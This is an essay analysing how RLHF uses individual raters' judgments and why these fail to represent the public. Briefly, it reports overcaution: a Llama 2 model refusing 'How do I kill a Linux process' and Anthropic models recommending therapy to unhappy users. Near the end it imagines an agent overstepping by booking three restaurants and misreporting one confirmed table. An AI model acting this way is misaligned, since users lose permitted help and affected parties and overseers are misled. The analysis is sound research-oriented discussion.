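# Why feedback from individuals fails to represent the public use of AI models

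## How does feedback from individuals shape a model, and in what sense is it private?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic turn these programs into assistants by fine-tuning them, which means training them further until they behave in chosen ways. Since 2022, much of that training has relied on people's judgments of single answers, usually through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). These raters, whom many papers call labelers or annotators, are mostly paid workers, and some early projects used only a few dozen.

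The assistants reach far more people than that. OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT in February 2026, according to the political theorist Hélène Landemore, quoted in Gardels's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It’s Too Late*. Critics doubt that a small number of people, each judging one answer at a time, can represent the interests of all those users and of everyone else their use affects. Assessing that doubt requires knowing how training uses each judgment.

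### From a choice between two answers to a changed model

A developer begins with a pretrained model, which can continue text from the web but hasn't been trained to follow requests. When OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-3, a pretrained model, for a short story in French about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it produced a list of other story requests. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give this example in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, where they describe how they fine-tuned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Other developers later used much the same method.

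To build InstructGPT, researchers started with about 13,000 prompts (a prompt is whatever the user types), had raters write good answers to them, and trained GPT-3 to imitate the answers. Raters then compared answers that the model wrote. For example, if a user asks for a review of a restaurant where the service was slow, the model might draft a measured review, A, and a scathing one, B. A rater marks A as better, and that choice is the rating. Raters ranked four to nine answers at a time, so each prompt yielded 6 to 36 pairs. This stage used about 33,000 training prompts.

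Fine-tuning needs a score for every answer the model tries out, far more than people could supply, so the researchers trained a second model to predict the raters' choices. This reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, r. A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects the numbers to the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

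If the two reviews score the same, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is one half. If A scores one point higher, it is about 0.73, and if A scores two points higher, about 0.88. As Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction. The formula has no term for the rater or for anyone else the review might concern.

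Training adjusts the reward model until the choices in the data come out as probable as possible. That is the same as minimising, across all the pairs, the loss

log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen))

With the chosen answer two points ahead the loss is 0.13, and with the chosen answer two points behind it is 2.13. (Anyone who goes to the literature should know that Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, print this loss with the sign reversed. Minimising their version would train the reward model to favour whatever the raters rejected. Lambert's own textbook has it right.)

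In the last stage the reward model takes the rater's place. The language model answers a fresh prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score higher. Leaving aside an optional term that protects older skills, the quantity to maximise is

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π is the probability that the model in training gives that answer, and π_SFT is the probability that the model would have given it after the imitation stage. β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from that earlier model. Without the penalty, training tends to find answers that the reward model overrates. Each training episode ends after one answer, so the objective does not count what the user does with the review or what then happens to the restaurant.

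Judged by raters' preferences, the method worked very well. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from the GPT-3 with 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues also hired raters who had produced no training data, and this group favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate. Evidently, a fairly small number of ratings can change a model's behaviour a great deal, so it matters who provides them.

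Developers have since changed this method. Direct preference optimisation trains the language model directly on the chosen and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reports that Meta and Alibaba have both used it. With AI feedback, a language model, rather than a person, compares the answers. That model can work from a written standard, a document in which a developer sets out how its model should behave. Anthropic calls its standard a constitution, and OpenAI's is the Model Spec.

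### What the method takes for granted

Lambert and colleagues went through the history of RLHF, back to the beginnings of decision theory, and drew out ten premises. They call four of them assumptions, meaning explicit premises from the theory: that people have preferences and goals, that all of these can be quantified and measured, that a higher reward score corresponds to better behaviour, and that an optimal solution to the problem of maximising reward exists. The other six they call presumptions, which practitioners rely on without stating them:

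- Finite data are enough to reach optimal solutions in complex environments.
- Reward functions remain good targets even though users' preferences shift with time and context.
- Choices between pairs of answers can serve as a basis for human values.
- Training one model can represent many users' preferences, by aggregating and comparing individual utilities.
- The only preferences in the model come from the data that developers collected for the purpose.
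- RLHF extracts users' preferences uniformly.

Some of these presumptions matter more than others. A developer who only wants a better assistant doesn't need an optimal solution. OpenAI's researchers never held the fifth presumption, since they write that a model's behaviour also depends on the underlying model and the text it learned from. The presumptions about shifting preferences and about many users in one model are harder to dismiss, because a single score per answer cannot record that two people want different things, or that one person has changed her mind.

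### Private in what sense?

Calling this feedback "private" can mislead, because it is private only in a narrow sense. OpenAI's researchers instructed InstructGPT's raters to work out what the person who wrote the prompt wanted, and to consider whether an answer was truthful or harmful, rather than simply report their own taste. Whether the resulting ratings express anyone's real preference is a separate question. The raters also did not work in isolation, since the researchers answered their questions about hard cases in a shared chat room.

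Feedback is private in the sense that one person gives it. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one contractor label each comparison, so that contractor didn't have to defend the choice to a colleague who had chosen differently.

It is also about one exchange, and the rater goes by the answer on the screen. OpenAI at first asked raters whether an answer was "potentially harmful". The researchers dropped the question because it took too much speculation about how people would eventually use the text. I find this the most revealing detail in the paper, 

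a critic of RLHF might say, because harm to other people is exactly what a single exchange tends not to show. The researchers' defence is a fair one: a toxic sentence does damage in a live chatbot and may do good in the training data of a toxicity filter, and a rater has no way of telling which it is for. A rater who reads the two restaurant reviews can't tell whether the user ever ate there.

Finally, outsiders don't see the feedback. Lambert and colleagues observe that finished language models face heavy scrutiny, but developers have seldom released their reward models or evaluated them rigorously. Of the six model families in Chalkidis's survey, only Anthropic's came with published ratings, about 160,000 comparisons from 2022. Ratings go unpublished partly for commercial reasons. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* mentions that data vendors' default contracts often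 forbid buyers to release the data they bought.

In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), the American philosopher John Dewey defined a dealing between two people as private so long as its consequences stay mainly with them. When the consequences reach other people and are serious enough that someone ought to manage them, those other people form a public, whether or not they know about the dealing. Different dealings affect different people, so one assistant can have many publics.

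In the restaurant review example, the user and the company that runs the assistant are parties to the exchange. The restaurant's owner and staff are outside it, as are the people who read reviews to decide where to eat. The rater is hired to stand in for the user, so a developer could hire raters who resemble its users much more closely, or take ratings from the users themselves, without representing the owner any better.

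Ouyang and colleagues recognized much of this. They include the wider population "directly or indirectly affected" by the model among those with a stake in it, alongside the developer, its customers and the end users. They also warn that these groups' interests can conflict. For example, a customer may want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, which those people may not want. They claimed only to have fitted the model to a specific group of people for a specific application.

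Dewey's test also means that the complaint doesn't apply to every exchange. Many exchanges, such as a request to fix a spreadsheet formula, don't affect outsiders in ways worth regulating, and for those exchanges a competent stand-in for the user may be enough.

### Who the raters were, and what developers disclose

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data company. A screening test measured how closely candidates agreed with the researchers in flagging sensitive text and ranking answers, with a soft cutoff of 75%. The researchers also graded candidates' own replies to delicate prompts, looking for about 6 out of 7, and asked which topics and cultural groups each candidate felt able to judge. They kept the team small to make communication easier, and they acknowledge that it did not represent the people who would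 use the models or be affected by them. The contractors lived mostly in the United States and Southeast Asia. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, about three quarters were under 35 and nine in ten had a degree, though so few replies are weak evidence.

In 2022, according to Chalkidis, Anthropic recruited US-based workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and kept the most prolific, without filtering them by agreement. It mostly let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, hoping to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. OpenAI selected raters partly for agreeing with its researchers, and neither company drew a sample of any population.

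Companies then collected more data but described it in less detail. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 in 2023 but did not say how many raters made them. Chalkidis used ten questions to assess the public documents of six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, and graded the answers from 0 (no information) to 4 (complete). For three of the six families, the developers disclosed good information in early projects but far less, or none, in later releases. For Claude 4, in 2025, Anthropic stated that it works with data platforms that engage and manage the workers. Chalkidis found no explanation in the Claude 4 and GPT-5 documents of whether or how the companies use human ratings.

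This is one author's grading of documents up to September 2025, and a gap in a document doesn't prove a change in practice. Chalkidis suggests explanations besides secrecy: companies now write more about reasoning and other new capabilities, may have nothing new to report about human feedback, and increasingly rely on AI feedback. Meta acknowledged with Llama 3 that models had generated most of its training data for this stage.

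Developers still buy human ratings. Lambert describes a market in which a smaller contract costs around $500,000 and the vendor delivers the data in weekly batches over about six weeks. He also reports that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it, and that the balance of human and AI ratings used for the latest models is unknown.

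### When a model does the rating

Developers have disclosed more about their written standards. Anthropic's 2023 post *Claude's Constitution* describes a training process in two phases. The model first learns to criticise and revise its own answers using a list of principles. AI feedback based on the same principles then takes over the choice between answers. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced the list with a much longer document. The post introducing it, *Claude's new constitution*, explains that Claude itself uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. The document covers Anthropic's "mainline, general-access Claude models" but not all of its specialised ones.

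*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists as its authors Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith, who led the work, followed by Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan, Holden Karnofsky, "several Claude models, and many other contributors". Anthropic adds that Askell wrote most of the text and that Carlsmith wrote significant parts of many sections. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) counted fifteen external reviewers in the acknowledgements, two of them Catholic clergy. In the essay that Gardels quotes, Landemore objects that the tens of millions of people who talk to Claude had no such role.

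When a model does the rating, the number of raters matters much less. The wording of the standard matters more, and so does the model's interpretation of it, which is shaped by earlier training that developers also designed and approved. InstructGPT had already shown how much ratings depend on instructions. OpenAI's raters put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling the training data, but the researchers told them to reverse that priority for the final evaluations. If a model replaced the raters, someone would still have to decide which of these to prioritize.

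A published constitution has one advantage over a store of ratings: anyone can read it and object. Anthropic made a similar case in 2023, when it contrasted explicit values with values that human feedback sets implicitly. But objecting to a text after publication gives people less power than helping to write it, and a restaurant owner can't tell from the text alone whether the model ranked the measured review above the scathing one.

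## What does a single rating record?

When a rater rates a measured restaurant review above a scathing one, the developer records her choice but not her reason. She may have picked the review she thought the developer wanted, the one most diners would prefer, or the one she believes an assistant should write. These can be different reviews, so what the developer can fairly claim about its ratings depends on which of them it asked raters to pick.

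In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles a rater might have. In the first, extension, raters apply the developer's judgment to cases the developer has no time to look at. In the second, evidence, they give the developer new information about the facts or about what a community thinks. In the third, authority, they have some right to decide how the model behaves because they represent the wider population.

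### One song lyric under three accounts

Suppose a user asks for the lyrics of a popular song that contains a slur, and the model prints the slur in full. Ten raters judge whether the answer is offensive, and seven say it is.

If the raters' job is to extend the developer's own judgment to more cases, the developer should hire people who tend to share its views and ask them a question such as "Which best fits company policy?" It can check their answers against those its own staff wrote for a set of test cases. Any disagreement among the ten raters counts as error, so a plain yes is enough to train on. If the developer decides that the seven raters were wrong, it has no reason to defer to them.

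If the job is evidence, the developer wants to learn what a community finds offensive. The raters should resemble that community, or know it well, and the question becomes "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" A plain yes would now discard the result, which is that about 70% object. Testing raters against staff answers would be a mistake, and so would dropping those who disagree with the rest, because a divided community ought to produce divided ratings. (Questions of fact work differently. To learn whether a model has a medication dose right, a developer needs people with the relevant knowledge, and agreement among them is a good sign.)

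Authority requires raters drawn at random from the population. The developer asks them whether the model should be able to give this answer, and accepts their verdict even when it disagrees with them. Majority vote is the default rule, though Coyne notes that some philosophers are sceptical of it. Being hired as a rater is not enough to gain this kind of authority, which in his view requires a representative group, a sort of "mini-legislature", and a developer that consents to be bound by it.

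OpenAI's InstructGPT project was a case of extension. Its researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", and about forty trained raters are plenty for that purpose. The same forty would be poor evidence about the public. Even a random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, and screening for agreement with OpenAI's researchers adds a bias that hiring more people in the same way wouldn't reduce. The forty would also have no standing as an authority. A randomly chosen panel of that size might have some claim to speak for a population, but it loses that claim once the developer has screened out people who disagree with it.

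So the objection that a few dozen raters can't represent the public doesn't apply to a developer that never claimed they did. But that developer is admitting that it made the decisions itself, and it has to defend doing so. Coyne accepts developers making the decisions on matters such as tone, because a company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks to people. For offensiveness he recommends gathering evidence about community standards, and for politically controversial questions he recommends authority. He objects most strongly to developers who control the judgments while advertising them as someone else's. The raters then seem responsible for harmful answers, when the developer retains most of the responsibility.

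Many projects never settle the question. OpenAI instructed raters to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without making clear by whose standard, and Coyne suspects that this confusion partly explains why raters so often disagree. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers let raters interpret "harmless" for themselves, and said their goal was to test training techniques rather than define the word. Coyne reads their project as evidence-gathering, but if that was their goal, the ratings needn't be evidence about harm at all. Others have since widely adopted the data. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of the data, reports that conceptual failures and quality problems in the ratings can make models behave less safely towards some demographic groups than others.

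### Is there a preference to record?

Each of these accounts assumes that the rater has a judgment to give. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that raters often have none, and draws on sixty years of behavioural research to explain where their ratings come from instead.

One explanation is that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when the same people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers on several issues barely correlated. Researchers call these answers non-attitudes and think people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. People also construct preferences when asked. They choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of 10% mortality, though the two are the same. A constructed preference may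 be real while it lasts, but different wording can change it. Finally, two people can read the same question differently. "Helpful" might mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another, and each may apply their own reading consistently.

Some ratings are still useful. Ghafouri and colleagues expect preferences to be stable when one answer is plainly better. They also accept that a rater who picks A three times out of four has a weak preference that training can reasonably use.

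Researchers searched two public datasets for pairs of closely similar items that the same person had scored, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, where people scored chatbot answers, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where people scored the harmfulness of requests, 240 of 673 pairs (36%) were.

Both figures overstate how inconsistent people's ratings are. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 pairs involved the same answer to the same prompt, and a person may reasonably give different answers different scores. In PluriHarms, four of the seven pairs of requests weren't equivalent. For instance, one description of animal cruelty was more graphic than the other. For those four pairs, the paper's appendix treats a gap of more than 15 points in the expected direction as correct, yet about 106 of the 240 "inconsistencies"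 are such gaps. Without them, the rate falls to about 20%.

Some of the remaining cases are hard to dismiss. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to the same noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The paper sorts 44 exact repeats into 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 mistakes (such as a high score for a reply that only echoed the user) and one real but unsettled opinion. Carelessness might explain more cases than the 4 mistakes, although Ghafouri and colleagues say that inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks.

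The sorting relied on the coders' judgment, and their assumption that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting partly determined the result. All 25 non-attitudes concerned small talk or questions of fact, rather than the moral, political and other matters of opinion where the paper expects the problem to do most damage. On those matters, the instability mostly seemed to come from preferences people had formed on the spot.

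The paper's headline figure is that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict, harmful or not, for 18.6% of prompts. "Inconsistent" has a different meaning here. It refers to a ratio, which the paper computes for each rater and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm:

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / expected variance of equally many of that rater's scores picked at random

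A rater's scores can vary widely without her contradicting herself. If she sees little harm in a question about how schools record grades and a great deal in a request for a pupil's home address, her ratings on privacy will show a large variance.

The appendix describes a simulation that took majority verdicts from five raters at a time. The verdict changed for 17 prompts when all five came from the more consistent half of the raters, and for 11 when all five came from the less consistent half. The appendix doesn't give the total number of prompts, so readers can't reconstruct the 18.6% (17 would be 18.6% of about 91). Dropping half the raters at random would also change some close verdicts, but the appendix doesn't report how many. The abstract's other figure, a shift of 13 points in the mean rating, is the difference between the two groups of raters. If the groups are equal halves, dropping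 one moves the overall mean by only about half that.

More inconsistent raters still tend strongly to give lower harm ratings (r = −0.65). Ghafouri and colleagues take this to mean that unstable raters are too permissive. It could also mean that people who distinguish between cases within a theme find more of them acceptable. The paper leaves open whether filtering raters in this way would improve a reward model.

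### What the task adds

A rating also depends on what the developer tells the rater to ignore. Under the guidelines in *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a paper on training models that handle images as well as text, raters score helpfulness from 0 to 3 without considering safety or moral responsibility. A rater appalled by a clear and complete answer to a dangerous question must still score it as helpful. Coyne favours splitting the task into separate qualities, which may well produce cleaner data, but a 3 for helpfulness doesn't show that the rater approved of the answer.

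How a developer collects ratings can also produce behaviour that no rater asked for. At one stage, Anthropic's models recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) attributes this to training that put too much weight on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness, which it calls an intuitive result of the data collection procedure. The models had never learned what a sophisticated reply to a harmful request might look like beyond the first turn of a conversation. Anthropic partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

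The best evidence that task design matters comes from *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), in which researchers randomly assigned raters to one of five versions of a task labelling hate speech and offensive language. They then trained BERT, an older language model, separately on the labels from each version. The share of text labelled as hateful or offensive differed considerably between versions, and so did the predictions of the resulting models.

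A rating also depends on what the rater believes about the system. If a self-driving car can take either a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from the edge, a rater who trusts the car will prefer the cliff road and one who doesn't will prefer the detour, even if they share the goal of arriving quickly and safely. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) tested this with videos from a driving simulator. Some participants first watched the car drive well, some watched it crash, and a control group watched neither. All of them then compared 15 pairs of clips showing legal driving, with one clip in each pair faster and the other more cautious.

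People who had seen the crash leaned more towards the cautious clips than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis included only answers given with extremely high confidence, from 138 of the 259 participants. This is modest evidence, and it comes from driving rather than text. The same thing could plausibly happen with a chatbot. For example, a rater who expects users to check medical advice might be more lenient towards a bold answer.

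### Does the noise average out?

A developer could accept all this and reply that single ratings are known to be noisy, but that a reward model trained on tens of thousands of them learns only what they have in common.

The reply is right about random error. Suppose that 90% of the raters who have an opinion prefer A, but that 40% of all raters have no opinion and choose at random. Then 74% of the ratings favour A. The gap between the two scores in the Bradley–Terry formula shrinks from 2.2 to about 1.0, so the reward model learns a weaker preference, but still for A.

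Averaging does not remove errors that raters share. Suppose each score is the rater's considered view, plus a personal error, plus a shift that the wording causes in everyone's score. Averaging n independent scores divides the typical personal error by √n but leaves the shift unchanged. If personal errors are about 20 points, averaging the scores of a hundred raters reduces that error to about 2 points, while a shared shift of 15 points remains 15 even with a million raters.

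The PluriHarms data seem to contain both kinds of error. One pair of questions asked how to reverse-engineer an app to find its weaknesses, and differed mainly in the purpose the asker gave. Of the people who rated both, 22% gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the averages were 48.2 and 49.3, so the individual errors cancelled. Another pair, which asked for ways to get round a nuclear reactor's safety controls, averaged 79.6 and 64.7, and more raters wouldn't close that gap. The reactor requests may not be equivalent, since one mentions ignoring alarms and the other mentions maximising power output, which sounds more like engineering. A single researcher judged them to be the same. The randomised experiment in *Annotation Sensitivity* avoids this problem because it varied the task instead.

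More elaborate statistics can't remove a shared shift if every rating comes from the same version of the task, because there is no other version to compare it with. Replacing people with language models doesn't help either. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026), seven models labeled 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech under 12 defensible versions of the task. Their labels were reliable but sensitive to the task's design.

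Working conditions could have a similar effect. Raters under time pressure tend to fall back on superficial features of an answer, and a whole team may be working to the same quota. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a framework for auditing bias from the raters' state, and cites press reports that OpenAI used Kenyan workers paid less than $2 an hour to make ChatGPT less toxic. But low pay alone doesn't show which way the ratings lean, and the evidence for an effect of working conditions is weaker than the evidence for an effect of wording.

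Pollsters have long had to deal with errors of this kind. *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, 2026) judges RLHF by the standards of survey research, using OpenAI's public documents since 2017. It concludes that RLHF falls short in asking questions that measure what they are supposed to, defining a population, and combining and interpreting the answers. It also likens RLHF to content moderation, because RLHF determines what a model may produce. Which comparison fits depends on the rater's role. A developer that offers its ratings as evidence about the public should meet a pollster's standards. Raters who apply company policy are closer to moderators, and the objection to their work is that outsiders can hardly examine the rules once training has built them into a model.

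Some of the checks a pollster would want are cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that showing raters 5% of the items a second time would add $250 to a $5,000 job, and giving different raters different wordings costs little beyond writing them. But neither check would reveal that a rater always takes "helpful" to mean comforting, so the developer would have to ask her how she interprets the word.

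## How does use after release differ from the conditions in which ratings were gathered?

Raters judge prompts that a developer gives them. If the public later asks for much the same things, the ratings can serve them well. If people ask for other things, the developer is relying on the reward model to generalize to cases it wasn't trained on. AI companies now publish a good deal about what people ask for but hardly anything about the prompts they currently give raters, so comparisons of the two must rely mostly on older information about rater prompts.

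### What people ask for

The most detailed picture of ChatGPT comes from a team based mostly at OpenAI. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, sampled about 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts between May 2024 and June 2025, took one message from each, and had a language model sort the messages by topic. The model also read up to ten earlier messages, since a request such as "10 more" makes no sense alone. No researcher saw what anyone had written. The mix of topics changed considerably within a year:

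| Topic | July 2024 | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance (tutoring, how-to advice, ideas) | about 29% | about 29% |
| Writing | 36% | 24% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help (including programming) | 12% | about 5% |
| Multimedia (making or analysing images and other media) | 2% | just over 7% |

Total messages grew more than fivefold over the same year, so writing requests more than tripled, but other uses grew faster. The share of messages unrelated to paid work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025, mainly because existing users changed their habits. So a developer whose prompts perfectly matched its customers' use in 2024 would have had a poor match a year later, even with the same customers. The work-related share kept falling until December 2025, according to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026).

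ChatGPT has since reached 1.2 billion weekly users, according to an OpenAI figure reported in RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026). In The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*, Adam Fry, who leads OpenAI's consumer product, says that early users mostly wanted help with writing and code, but that over the past year they have moved into looking up people, places and products, and asking about money and health. The article also reports that 250 million people use the voice features each week.

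The users have changed too. In the data behind OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), more than half of active users write mainly in a language other than English, and within six months of signing up, people double the number of distinct tasks they have tried. Habits also differ by country, with multimedia accounting for 7.8% of messages worldwide but more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026).

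People use Claude and ChatGPT for different things. Coding was the top use of Claude in February 2026, at 35%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*, whereas programming made up 4.2% of the ChatGPT messages that Chatterji and colleagues sampled. Claude's use is also becoming more varied. In data from November 2025, Anthropic (2026) found over 3,000 distinct work tasks, and the ten most common made up 24% of conversations. By February they made up 19%, so a rating set confined to those ten tasks would have missed about four fifths of conversations.

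Businesses that build Claude into their own software mostly hand tasks over to it instead of working on them with it. In 2025 Anthropic classed 77% of their use as automation of this kind, compared with about half of use in the Claude app.

All these records have gaps. Chatterji and colleagues left out business accounts, minors, deleted conversations and anyone who had refused to let OpenAI train on their messages. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which continues the series to September 2026, probably understates business and technical use, according to its notes, because it excludes company accounts and the coding agent Codex. Use by people who refuse to share their conversations is even harder to estimate, and these people may well have the most sensitive questions.

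Outsiders can't read these conversations. Their best substitute is WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a public website if they agreed to have their transcripts published. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) sampled about 100,000 of these conversations and found that 67% contained at most two messages from the user, and that in 3% the user just said hello.

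### What the raters saw

For InstructGPT, raters worked mainly on prompts that OpenAI's customers had typed into its developer site. About 46% of these prompts asked the model to generate new text, according to Ouyang and colleagues. In the ChatGPT sample, only about a tenth of messages asked for new writing, because two thirds of writing requests were for changes to text the user had supplied. This comparison is rough, since the two sets of categories don't match exactly. Around 96% of the InstructGPT data was in English.

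Comparing a research project from 2022 with a product of 2026 is a little unfair, because OpenAI may now buy plenty of ratings in Spanish and Portuguese. The leading developers no longer describe their rating data in any detail, so outsiders can't tell how large the mismatch is today.

Academic researchers mostly rely on a few public rating sets. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, used six of them, including Anthropic's set from 2022. Others contain votes on rival chatbots' answers, preferences about summaries of Reddit posts and news articles, and GPT-4's ratings of other models. The tests were in English and left out code generation and reasoning, so the results offer little evidence about uses such as a Brazilian sending in a photograph or a company handing over its bookkeeping.

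### What happens after the answer

Raters mostly see short exchanges. Anthropic's 2022 models had learned too little about handling harmful requests beyond the first turn, and WildChat is no better as a guide to long conversations. This matters most when the effect of an answer depends on what came before. A comforting reply to a lonely user may deserve its high rating, but no rater sees the whole month of conversations needed to judge whether the thirtieth such reply still helps him.

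Only 1.9% of the ChatGPT messages concerned relationships or personal reflection, but at June 2025 volume that comes to about 50 million messages a day.

When a model works as an agent, taking actions through other software, the text that raters judge may be the least important part of its work. OpenAI's agent Dots can order groceries and reserve tables on its own virtual computer, and some American subscribers can let it authorise purchases. Suppose a user asks an agent to book dinner for four on Saturday. The agent books tables at three restaurants to be safe, then replies that the table is confirmed. A rater would score the reply well because it is true, short and polite, but two restaurants would be holding tables for people who won't come.

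A rater could read the full log of what the agent did, but *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) notes that a typical log can contain hundreds of calls to other programs. For code, developers can partly replace the rater with an automatic test of whether the program runs, but no such test exists for whether a booking was fair to the restaurant.

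### How much accuracy is lost on unfamiliar cases?

A distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was trained or tested on and the cases it handles in use. Lin and colleagues distinguish prompt shift, in which people ask for different things, from response shift, in which the prompts stay the same but the answers come from another model. Response shift happens when a developer updates its model and keeps its old ratings.

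Researchers trained reward models on one rating set at a time and tested them on that set and five others. Accuracy fell on the unfamiliar sets for all three language models they built on. They also compared training a separate reward model with direct preference optimisation, which doesn't use one. The two methods did about equally well on familiar data, where the separate model was more accurate in 52% of runs. On unfamiliar data, it was more accurate in 95% of runs, by an average of 3 percentage points and a maximum of 7. This gap is in addition to the accuracy that both methods lost on unfamiliar data.

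One of their tests changed the prompts but not the raters. It trained models on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles, and the same people had judged both. Direct preference optimisation again did worse. The models had 2 to 7 billion parameters, far fewer than commercial assistants, and larger models may handle new prompts better.

There is also good evidence that what a reward model learns from some raters applies to others. The InstructGPT researchers divided their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted 72.4% of the choices of raters they had learned from and 69.6% of the choices of the group left out. This small drop is consistent with the finding that newly hired raters liked InstructGPT about as well as the original ones did. However, all of these raters came through the same vendors, so the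 results provide little evidence beyond transfer between raters in one labour market.

Skills carried over to new tasks as well. InstructGPT followed instructions in other languages and answered questions about code, although both were rare in its fine-tuning data. It sometimes answered in English when the question was in another language. Lin and colleagues also trained a reward model on one set of prompts and used it to improve a language model on a different set. Over two rounds, the language model's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9%. GPT-4 also supplied the ratings used to train the reward model, so this shows transfer between prompts rather than between people.

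A developer can reasonably expect a reward model to be somewhat worse on unfamiliar requests, but still useful. How much this matters depends on how common those requests become.

### A worked example

Suppose that 70% of a developer's ratings concern editing text, 20% concern factual questions and 10% concern personal advice. After release, these categories make up 30%, 30% and 40% of use. The reward model picks the answer users prefer 80% of the time for editing, 70% for facts and 55% for advice. For simplicity, assume that raters and users would agree about any given pair of answers, so that only the mix of requests differs.

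Test on stored ratings: 0.70 × 80% + 0.20 × 70% + 0.10 × 55% = 75.5%

Real use: 0.30 × 80% + 0.30 × 70% + 0.40 × 55% = 67.0%

The reward model was always bad at judging advice and now has to judge more of it, though it hasn't become worse at any task. The stored test contained too little advice to reveal this weakness.

If the developer knows the real shares, it can correct the test by weighting each rating by the real share of that type of use divided by its share of the sample. The weights are about 0.43 for editing, 1.5 for facts and 4 for advice, and the corrected test gives 67%. This result is less precise because the advice ratings, a tenth of the sample, now account for two fifths of it. Ten thousand ratings weighted this way are about as informative as 4,600 drawn from real use. Reweighting the test also corrects only the measurement. To improve the model's advice, the developer has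 to train with the new weights or collect more ratings of advice.

Now suppose the sample had contained no advice. The weight for advice would be 40% divided by zero, which is undefined. The developer could still reweight editing and facts, which are equally common in real use, and would get 75%. But the true figure is 45% plus 0.4 times the reward model's accuracy on advice, which the sample doesn't measure. The true figure could be anywhere from 45% to 85%. If accuracy on advice is 55%, as before, the true figure is 67% and the reweighted test is eight points too high.

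The same problem can occur within a category. Health questions might be about sore throats when the ratings are collected and, two years later, about whether to stop taking a medicine. Reweighting would make the old health ratings count more, but it would not make them more relevant to the new questions.

### Agreement with ratings is not success in use

Even a test with exactly the right mix measures only agreement with recorded choices. Lambert and Calandra report in *The Alignment Ceiling* that reward models typically predict 60 to 75% of ratings held back from training, compared with 50% for guessing. Developers then train the language model to increase the reward, but they judge the finished assistant by other measures. Success at one of these stages does not mathematically guarantee success at the next, a problem Lambert and Calandra call objective mismatch.

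Their best-known example is a Llama 2 chat model that refused to answer "How do I kill a Linux process" (that is, stop a running program), apparently because of the word "kill". More prompts from programmers might have prevented that refusal. A wider range of prompts wouldn't help with the restaurant review, because the ratings don't record what happened to the restaurant afterward.

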